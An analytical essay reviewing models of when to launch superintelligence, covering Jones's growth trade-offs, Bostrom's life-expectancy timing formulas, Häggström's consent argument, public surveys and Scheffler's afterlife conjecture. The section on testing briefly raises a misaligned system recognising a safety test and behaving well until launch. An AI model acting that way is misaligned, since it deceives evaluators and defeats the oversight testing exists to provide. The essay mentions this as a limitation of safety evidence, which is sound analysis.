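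That still seems to contradict Bostrom, who thinks anyone who gives full weight to future generations should put safety first. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice Jones gives the planner. If AI is the only way to double everyone's lifespan, and the planner must launch it now or never, refusing means every later generation lives half as long as it could have. Waiting can be better if the planner has that option. If a long future is worth 1 with present lifespans and 2 with doubled lifespans, launching now with a 25% risk is worth 1.5, while waiting 50 years until the risk is 5% is worth almost 1.9. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and says calculations like his apply once it can't fall any further.

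He also assumes that longer lives don't reduce births enough to cancel the gain. If resources limit the population, longer lives may only replace the lives of people who would have been born later, and the total view then gives little reason to risk extinction to extend lives.

Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* corrects another assumption of the first model, that the economy stops growing forever once the AI is turned off. If the economy would grow at 2% without the AI, the best running time with near-log utility falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its starting level. The pause helps only when the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the cut is 10%. At higher curvatures, the planner would run the AI so briefly that a slightly lower yearly risk makes little difference, but the pause still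 delays the gains.

The ceiling on well-being is also open to doubt. Houlden cites Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person today can live better than an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago, because medicines and many other goods didn't exist then. Bostrom's reply about Bill Gates is similar. If AI keeps inventing new kinds of goods, the ceiling may rise, which would make the planner more willing to take risks for growth.

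### Spending money to reduce the risk

Jones's later work lets the planner pay for safety. His 2025 presentation starts from a typical American estimate of $10 million for the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. That would be worth about 5% of national income a year for 20 years, even if nobody cares about future generations.

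How much to spend also depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. Jones ran ten million simulations in which the risk without any spending ranged from 0% to 2%, and spending could remove anywhere from none to nearly all of it. The best amount to spend averaged about 8% of national income if people cared only about themselves, and about 18% if they also gave some weight to a future population of the same size. So people alive today have a strong selfish reason to pay for safety, including those who would accept a 25% risk for a longer life if they could not reduce that risk.

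Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that "weak links", the tasks AI can't yet do, will delay rapid growth, but the dangers may come sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system long before it transforms the economy. In his first model, this would lower g and raise δ. If growth reached only 5% and the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the planner should leave the AI off at every curvature in the table.

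## Choosing a launch date for superintelligence by life expectancy

Jones's planner should accept a 25% risk of extinction if launching AI now were the only way to double everyone's lifespan. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would make remaining lives 35 times as long, and lets a planner who counts only people now alive choose when to launch it. He compares these people to a patient who will die of severe heart disease unless she has an operation that might kill her, and who must decide whether and when to have it.

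In replies to readers of the copy he posted on a discussion forum, Bostrom describes this as one component of a more complicated view of morality. He had also planned to work out the best launch date when future generations count, but says he may never do so. He calls the paper version 1.0 and expects to revise it. In the original, he calls it "clear" that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the forum copy he calls this only "plausible", which fits his models better.

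### Launching now or never

The simplest model allows two choices, launching at once or never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 more years to live. If the launch succeeds, she has 1,400, and if it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a catastrophe probability of x, launching raises her life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, giving her 60 instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. If each year after a successful launch were twice as good as a year now, the two break-even risks would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

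These figures assume that failure has a value of zero. Some misaligned systems might leave people alive, so Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable chance that everyone dies. One of his readers worried about failures worse than death, in which people survive in permanent servitude. If failure would be as bad for people as 1,400 good years would be good, the break-even risk drops from 97% to 49%.

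Bostrom told another reader that the model shows only the risk above which launching stops raising life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said that whether anyone may impose such a gamble on others is a separate question. Launching below the break-even risk can also be a bad choice for the people taking the gamble. If the risk is 90% today and will be 50% in ten years, launching today gives people an expected 140 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. But waiting ten years gives them about 550, even if 2.5% of them die each year.

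### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's second model includes this option. It uses the following quantities:

- m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m<sub>1</sub> is the death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p<sub>0</sub> is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- g is the fraction by which safety work reduces that probability each year. In continuous time this is a rate of r = −ln(1 − g).

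If the launch happens after t years, a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years she gains if it does.

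To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer when the current risk is p. Per year of waiting, the risk falls by rp. She has a chance m<sub>0</sub> of dying in the meantime, but this costs her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. She also gets an extra year of ordinary life, which is worth a fraction m<sub>1</sub> of the 1,400 years. The gains and losses balance when

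rp + m<sub>1</sub> = m<sub>0</sub>(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which she should stop waiting:

p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r)

The best wait is the time it takes for the risk to fall that far:

t = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk reaches 18.6%. A system that starts with a 5% risk is already below that level, so there is no reason to wait. The wait is about 8 months if the risk starts at 20% and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. The table gives the best wait for other rates of progress.

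| Yearly fall in risk | Starting at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The first row looks reckless, since it favours launching at once with an even chance of killing everyone. But if safety work removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, waiting lowers a 50% risk by half a percentage point a year while 2.5% of people die. When progress is very fast, there is no need to wait long. The long waits all come from high starting risks combined with slow or moderate progress. (Bostrom's own table has a slip here. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

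### How little a longer wait costs

The best launch date is not much better than the dates around it, for example when the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 1,006 |

Waiting 8 months instead of launching immediately adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years reduces each person's life expectancy by about 2% and removes more than a third of the risk.

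Even slight concern for later generations lengthens the wait. One of Bostrom's readers reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those who come after them. The wait in this case rose from 8 months to 11 years, and it rose by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table. On the total view, with a hundred trillion people expected to follow, the fall in risk from 18.6% to 6.3% is worth about 12 trillion lives.

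### The death rate behind the short waits

The length of the wait depends most on the premise that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. This constant rate gives a life expectancy of 40 years, as Bostrom intends, but it also implies 200 million deaths in the first year among the world's eight billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.78%. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, when they are old. A constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

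This doesn't affect the launch-or-never model, which depends only on total life expectancy, but it greatly affects the best date, because the stopping rule uses the death rate at the moment of decision. With a death rate of 0.78% instead of 2.5%, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes about 11 years instead of 8 months. These waits are slightly too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, several of Bostrom's short waits seem too short even for a planner who counts only the living.

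If only the long future counts, delay does harm only because humanity might go extinct in the meantime, as in Binder's model. At the 0.1% yearly hazard in the earlier example, the best delay in the 20% case is about 29 years. The next table compares the three death rates when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The first row is Bostrom's, and the other two use different hazards in the same calculation.

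| What makes waiting costly | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.78% of people die each year | 6% | None | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, only the long future counts | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |

All three planners face the same system and expect the same progress in safety. They disagree about the launch date because a person's death and a civilisation's death are different losses, and under present conditions a person's death comes much sooner.

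By comparison, the length of the new lives matters little once they are long enough. Bostrom told a reader that he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". If a successful launch gave people a million years instead, the wait from 20% in his model would fall only from 8 months to 5. With 200 years, the wait would be two and a half years, and with 60 years, about 11 years. Someone who expects centuries of extra life mainly wants to be alive when the launch succeeds, so adding even more years has little effect on the best launch date.

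### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

Bostrom then adds three features to the model, one at a time. The first is a pure time preference of 3% a year. The second makes each year after a successful launch twice as good as a year now. The third gives extra years of life diminishing value, with the same curvature of 0.26 as before. The waits below are Bostrom's and again assume that risk falls by 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from the formulas in his appendices.

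| Model | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% time preference | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Time preference has by far the largest effect on the break-even risk. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one. Over 95% of the longer life's value falls within the first century, so people who discount their own lives at this rate have little selfish reason to care about the far future.

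Impatience can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on how much better life would be after the launch. If it would be no better, discounting only reduces the value of the distant years that people hope to gain, so they should wait longer. If it would be much better, impatient people want to launch sooner, because delay means more years of the worse life they have now. The next table shows the best wait from a starting risk of 50% at different rates of time preference.

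| | 0% | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life no better after launch | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Life twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |

Making life after the launch even better shortens the best wait only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate, the wait would be 4.1 years if that life were ten times as good, and however good it became, the wait would never fall below about 3.6 years. Anyone killed by the launch would get none of that life, so people should wait as long as safety work, by improving their chance of receiving it, raises its expected value faster than death and impatience reduce it.

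Diminishing value makes people more cautious, because the years they would lose in a failed launch are worth more to them than the distant years they would gain. The effect is modest at the curvature Bostrom chose, lowering the break-even risk from 97% to 93% in the launch-or-never model without discounting. Oddly, when the risk starts at 20% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is three days. This happens because the formula counts the years a person has left from today rather than her whole life, so it gives enormous value to the next few days.

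Bostrom thinks that giving priority to people who are badly off would make the best launch date earlier, since many of them are old or sick and do not have long to live.

### A pause after the system exists

So far, the planner could launch at any time and safety improved at a steady rate. In reality, nobody can launch a superintelligence yet. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the years before a system is ready and a pause between then and its full deployment. He expects the fastest progress on safety to come at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at these rates:

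- 5% a year for the five years before the system is ready;
- 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause;
- 25% a year for the following year;
- 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk. The risk falls to about 15.5% by the time the system is ready, and to 10.8% after the first 3.6 months of a pause. The best choice is to launch after a pause of 9.4 months, when the risk is about 9.4%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk today is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

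The same two pauses, 3.6 months and 1.3 years, recur across the eight scenarios in Bostrom's paper. They are the points at which he assumes progress slows. The model therefore supports pausing while research on the finished system is unusually productive, but it provides no evidence about how long that will be. If the productive period lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

If the planner can also speed up the years before the system is ready, Bostrom advises her to develop it quickly and then pause before launch, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the 20% case, she should skip all five of those years and then pause for 1.3 years. This brings the launch forward by about four and a half years but raises the risk at launch from 9.4% to 10.5%.

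The advice to hurry and then pause is much worse if developers build the system quickly but launch it without pausing. The risk is then 20%, about twice what it would have been under either plan. Hurrying could also make this outcome more likely. Several competitors that reach this point together will find it harder to stop than one with a comfortable lead, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead. The optimisation leaves this out because it assumes the planner can choose how long to pause, however quickly she built the system.

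### Launching when the evidence is good enough

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is. When the system becomes available, its true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test it each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test, and the planner updates her beliefs after each result.

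For example, suppose the system becomes available today with an average risk of 50%, and safety work lowers the average to 40% by the first test, about ten weeks later. If the system passes, the planner should put the risk at about 24%, and if it fails, at about 64%. She can then launch earlier or later depending on the result, which a fixed date would not allow.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the average pause before launch. In the scenario with five years of slow progress before the system is ready, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, where the system is available at once and later progress is faster, testing cuts the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk from 15% to 17%. People are better off with testing in both cases, because the extra waiting happens mostly when a system looks dangerous.

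The gains are small, at most 3.6% of the value of launching without tests. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are rare and crude. Only two take place in the first 1.3 years, and they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, because a system passes 90% of the time at the first level and 80% at the second. But he also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. If a misaligned system could recognise a test and behave well until the launch, passing would be much weaker evidence of safety. Testing is also worthless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

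### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine slowed ageing, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. In the basic model, suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate before the launch, the best wait would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years, and if it cut the death rate by 90%, to about 24 years. If it cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, people would have no reason to accept any risk, unless the launch would also make their lives better.

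Even the prospect of a treatment for aging could justify a later launch. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then be sensible to launch in 50 years, when AI could be very safe. On the model's figures, the annual death rate would be 2.5% for the first five years and 0.25% for the next 45, so waiting 50 years for more safety research would carry the same total risk of death as nine and a half years at today's rate.

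Lower mortality lengthens the best pause, but by less when people discount the future more heavily. For a system that is five years from ready and has an 80% risk today, an immediate fall in mortality to 1 in 1,400 raises the best pause from 2.2 years to 7.4 at a 3% discount rate. With the lower mortality and a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause is 22 years. Even people who never died might want to launch eventually, if they were somewhat impatient and expected a much better life afterwards.

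Preserving people after death would help in the same way, if it worked. A person with a 50% chance of later revival loses only half as much by dying during the wait, which has the same effect as halving the death rate. At the 3% chance in the earlier cryonics example, preservation would make almost no difference. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AI, although he thinks the social obstacles to cryonics are formidable.

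He treats anti-ageing medicine as a variation on the main model and never estimates how likely it is. Some of his readers saw this as a serious gap, because the case for launching quickly depends on people otherwise dying at the usual ages. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ordinary medicine would give people 1,400 years without superintelligence. Their life expectancy without it is then 176 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk in the launch-or-never model falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the break-even risk falls to 49%.

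Bostrom argues that medicine may help less in the short run, because new treatments usually need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He also thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than lower them, by making biological weapons easier to build or by destabilising politics. If the death rate doubled when the system became ready, the best pause in the 20% case would shrink from 9.4 to 3.6 months.

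### Whether a successful launch would deliver long lives soon

The models assume that mortality falls on the day of the launch, but clinical trials and slow distribution could also delay treatments invented by a superintelligence. At the model's death rate, about 40% of people would die before the treatments arrived if they came 20 years after the launch, but the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 95%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best wait before launching would rise from 8 months to 10. Each year's delay in the launch would still push the treatments back by a year, so the lag would reduce the benefit of launching without making it much less urgent.

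The possibility that the treatments never arrive matters more. Human ageing could prove harder to reverse than Bostrom supposes, even for an aligned superintelligence, or the people who control it could have other priorities. If success has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40, the break-even risk is 77% and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is almost three years. If the chance is 1%, the figures are 25% and 13 years. So the argument holds even with considerable doubt about life extension, but someone who thinks life extension very unlikely has little reason to hurry.

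### Whether there is a single launch, and what happens during a pause

Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may have no single launch date. Companies might release a series of increasingly capable systems and build them gradually into the economy. He thinks the same trade-offs would apply, which seems right for each step. But the benefits and the dangers may come from different steps. If narrower systems could deliver half of the reduction in mortality, people would already have that benefit when they decided whether to take the most dangerous step. With the death rate before launch halved, the wait from a 20% risk is again 6.6 years. A gradual process could also reveal problems while they were still small, though it might leave nobody able to choose a date.

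The models also require safety to keep improving during a pause, and whether it does depends on what the pause stops. Researchers can keep studying a system that developers have built but not deployed. They might learn much more slowly if governments have halted all work on advanced AI, because they would have no new systems to study.

Suppose a halt of this kind slows progress on safety from 10% a year to 2%. People now alive should then launch at once even at a 20% risk, whether the model uses Bostrom's death rate or the actual one, because safety would improve too slowly to make up for the deaths during a delay. For a planner who counts only the long future and faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the best wait rises from 29 years to about 71. Slower progress lengthens this planner's wait as long as progress doesn't stop altogether.

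## Who gains, who loses and who must consent

Bostrom's launch dates suit an average person with 40 years left, but many people have far more or less time than that. Someone of 80 may die before a safer launch is possible, while someone of 20 can probably wait for it. The table also applies his timing formula to remaining life expectancies of 10 and 60 years, again assuming that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

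| Years left on average | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months | 4.8 years |
| 40 | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |

Each person loses a lot if the launch happens on the other's preferred date. If the starting risk is 50%, waiting 12.7 years cuts the older person's life expectancy from about 700 years to 350, and launching after four months cuts the younger person's from about 1,000 years to 720.

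The formula understates this conflict because it assumes constant death rates. At actual American death rates, about 0.13% a year at age 30 and 5% at 80, the 80-year-old should accept a launch once the risk is below about 32%, while the 30-year-old should wait until it falls to about 0.5%. Her limit will rise as she ages.

People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose, and more to gain if a successful launch would make life much better. Poor people often die earlier too, and life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom notes that this narrows the gap in average remaining years without closing it.

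### Giving priority to the worse off

Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. In an example with a starting risk of 50%, one person has 10 years left and another has 60. If a year counts equally for both, launching after 4.2 years gives them the most expected years in total. If the older person's years count double, the best launch time is 2.4 years from now. If the younger person's count double, it is 6.8 years.

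When the launch should come therefore depends on whether the older or the younger person is worse off. If being badly off means having few years left, the older person is worse off, and the launch should come sooner. If it means having lived few years so far, the younger person is worse off, and the launch should come later. Being badly off could also mean having a short total lifespan.

Bostrom argues against counting the years people have already lived. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. Counting years already lived favours the 10-year-old. Bostrom finds it more plausible that their claims are equal, which follows from counting total lifespan, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger, which follows from counting years left. The example works well because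 both would otherwise die at the same age. Total lifespan can also explain why people want to treat a child before an 80-year-old, since without treatment the child would have a much shorter life.

Giving priority to people with short total lifespans doesn't clearly favour the young when choosing a launch date. In rich countries, children can expect decades of medical progress, and people of 100 have already lived longer than most children will. Bostrom expects that, if past trends continue, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lifespans. Since most people are younger than that, younger people can generally expect longer lives, so the priority generally favours older people. High infant mortality complicates the pattern in poor countries, and Bostrom leaves the question open.

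A breakthrough in ordinary medicine would strengthen this priority for the old. Suppose everyone still alive in 30 years will be able to live to 200. Most people now in their seventies will die before then, which makes them far worse off than their grandchildren. This prospect gives the young a reason to wait, but it gives a prioritarian more reason to hurry for the sake of the old.

However, Bostrom sets the weights by how people would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how each life would turn out, including after a failed launch. A 20-year-old killed by AI would be among the worst-off people across all the outcomes, because she would have had only 20 years of life. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its length, as in the example used for Lewis's argument. In the launch-or-never model, the break-even risk then falls from 96% to 86%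 for a 20-year-old with 60 years left, but only from 99% to 98% for a 75-year-old with 10 years left. Applied this way, priority for short lives favours caution, mostly for the sake of the young.

### If a life is complete at 70

The full cup view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life, reverses Bostrom's result. People over 70 have already had a full life. Younger people are worse off because they may not reach 70, and a failed launch would deprive them of the years this view counts as valuable.

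Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 46 of the 50 years before she turns 70. At the death rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, she would live about 49 of them. Those three extra years justify a risk of at most about 6%, compared with 96% if all years count equally. A risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year takes about 20 years to reach 6%. Superintelligence might also make her life much better, which would raise the acceptable risk. Bostrom rejects the full cup view, but he agrees that anyone who accepts it should want a significantly later launch.

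### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his catastrophe probability can also represent the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One of his readers applied this to the launch-or-never model, where the break-even risk is 97%. Suppose superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years between them, more than the 320 billion that all eight billion people would have without superintelligence. If only the total number of years matters, we should accept this deal, but nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

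The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse than this deal, because the deal leaves 240 million people who could still have descendants, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. The objection also applies at lower risks. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The equivalent deal would kill about 2.5 billion people for the benefit of the rest.

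Bostrom again replied that a break-even risk is not acceptable, partly because the simple model ignores how years of life are distributed. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. Random selection would give everyone an equal chance, but the results would be very unequal, which some egalitarians would mind.

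The point about equality is a weak defence, since at these odds any equality would probably come from everyone dying. The difference between killing people and allowing them to die matters more, but it is a better excuse for a government that declines to ban AI than for a company that launches a system it thinks might kill everyone. A simpler difference is consent. A dying patient may accept the risk of an operation that kills 97 patients in 100, but a surgeon may not kill 97 people to save three.

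### Whether people have to agree

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has started to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would say no, but at least the driver asked. Häggström argues that AI companies are putting eight billion people at much greater risk and have asked almost none of them.

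Häggström doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can simply be extended to projects like building advanced AI. Giving everyone a veto would block any project that affects very many people. But without a veto, some people face the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent at all. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks companies would need this consent even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because advanced AI would transform work and the rest of society.

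In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that in the surgery analogy the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis like his can inform a decision regardless of who should make it. This reasonably describes the paper's purpose, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may launch an AI without consent.

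Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new system separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%.

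Häggström requires consent to a launch but not to a delay. This is a problem because, if a healthy majority votes to wait, some old and sick people who would rather have taken the risk will die. One defence is that people have a right not to be put in danger, but no equal right to endanger others for the sake of their own rescue. If a passenger in the taxi were having a heart attack, the others might well agree to the jump, but the driver should still ask them. This defence seems right when the risk is large, but if the risk had fallen to one in a million, it would be much harder to justify letting the majority refuse. Voting also leaves out children, who have some of the strongest reasons to wait.

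Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again. In his basic model the delay would eventually end, because the risk keeps falling and people launch once it reaches a certain level. Decision-makers who always had the death rate of a 30-year-old American would launch at a risk of about 0.5%, which takes roughly 43 years to reach from 50%. Endless delay would need another cause, such as people fearing an immediate danger far more than a distant one and so postponing the launch each time the date arrived.

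### What people want for their families and descendants

Häggström also objects that Bostrom's models consider only how long and how well people live, when people also care about other things, including future generations. He suspects that an ordinary person would accept less than a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He regards it as a kind of paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and doesn't think that reply could justify a high risk of killing everyone.

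Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake than for her own. But young people also love their parents and grandparents, and may want an earlier launch for their sake. He thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out.

In the earlier example with two people and a starting risk of 50%, the person with 10 years left wants to launch in four months and the person with 60 years left wants to wait 12.7 years. If each values the other's years half as much as their own, they want to wait 2.4 and 6.8 years instead. Caring about each other brings them closer to agreement, but the best compromise is still to wait 4.2 years.

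The effects needn't cancel exactly. If the older person valued the younger one's years as much as their own, and the younger one cared nothing for the older, the compromise would put the launch 6.8 years away. Giving priority to the old also changes the balance, because it adds weight to everything they want, including a good future for the young. Counting the older person's wishes double would put the launch 2.4 years away if neither cared about the other, but 3.5 years away if each valued the other's years half as much as their own. These are differences of one to three years, so Bostrom's answer is roughly right for people who are already alive.

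This offsetting doesn't work for people who haven't been born. A woman of 40 may want a safer launch for the sake of her great-great-grandchildren, but they don't exist yet and can't want an earlier one for her sake, so nothing offsets her preference. In the earlier example, even slight concern for later generations lengthened the wait from 8 months to 11 years. Bostrom's paper sets aside preferences of this kind.

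### What surveys show about acceptable risk

Häggström's guess about ordinary people may be right, but three recent surveys that touch on the subject provide little direct evidence, because none asked what risk of extinction people would accept for a much longer life.

According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that current AI development is 4,000 times riskier than that, based on expert assessments. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, while even a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths. But a flight doesn't usually save its passengers from dying, and people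 might accept more risk from a technology that could save their lives.

Americans are divided on whether creating AI is wrong in principle. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The questions were about AI in general and did not specify any chance of catastrophe.

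Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Someone can rank other issues higher without agreeing to the risk. But so few voters would have chosen between candidates on the basis of AI that an American election held at that time could hardly have counted as the consent Häggström asks for.

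## Valuing humanity's survival while accepting one's own death

Someone who would refuse a thousand more years of life if they came with even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe may want other people to live after her. She can want this without accepting the total view. She might have no opinion about how many happy people the future should contain, and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

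In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that most of us already depend on later generations more than we realise. He uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own has ended, and doesn't believe that anyone survives death.

### Two ways for humanity to end

Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent just because they won't be there to see it, so they must care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture before deciding how to feel. Many would change what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in continuing, because a cure is probably a long way off and would help people only briefly even if she found it tomorrow. People would also have less reason to reform institutions,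 protect the environment or have children.

The asteroid case is horrifying partly because everyone you love dies. Scheffler removes this element in a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years, but everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan. In the novel, people still become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on those details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and feel detached from them. They would still want relief from severe pain, and would probably still value their friends.

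On ordinary assumptions, everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and nobody treats this as an emergency. The infertile world differs only in that no one comes afterwards. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the existence of unborn strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we can go on valuing things while knowing that we will die, but would find this much harder if we knew that humanity would die out. A selfish explanation for our distress is that the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. He replies that people wouldn't be calm about extinction even if robots could care for them.

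Even if people did lose heart, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make them believe, falsely, that later generations were coming. The drug would restore their enthusiasm, but he thinks they would see before taking it that it couldn't restore the point of their work. This suggests that people think the value of their work depends on later generations actually existing, but it doesn't show that they are right. Scheffler finds it hard to deny that the value of cancer research depends on later generations, but he is less sure about scholarship.

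The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that making a marvellous painting could be enormously satisfying even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that an artist without a future audience can believe a painting would be valuable and still be unable to face the hard work of producing it. Both claims are conjectures about how people would react.

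### How much depends on our lives being short

Altshuler accepts the conjecture but thinks the comparison with our own deaths is unfair. We have always known that we will die, and have chosen our projects accordingly. Since one person can achieve little in a lifetime, we join work that others will carry on. Immortal people might instead plan to sail around the universe or record the death of every star, and suddenly becoming mortal would ruin those plans. He concludes that we care about later generations because they give us some of the survival we can't have ourselves.

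Scheffler anticipates part of this objection. He thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start, so the shock of bad news can't be the whole explanation. But this reply doesn't address the point that our projects suit short lives. If Altshuler is right, radical life extension could make people depend less on their successors, since a researcher with 1,400 years ahead of her might expect to see the cure herself. Scheffler warns that believing in a personal afterlife can make people too ready to accept the end of life on Earth, and expecting a very long life might do the same.

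### Whether our values need death

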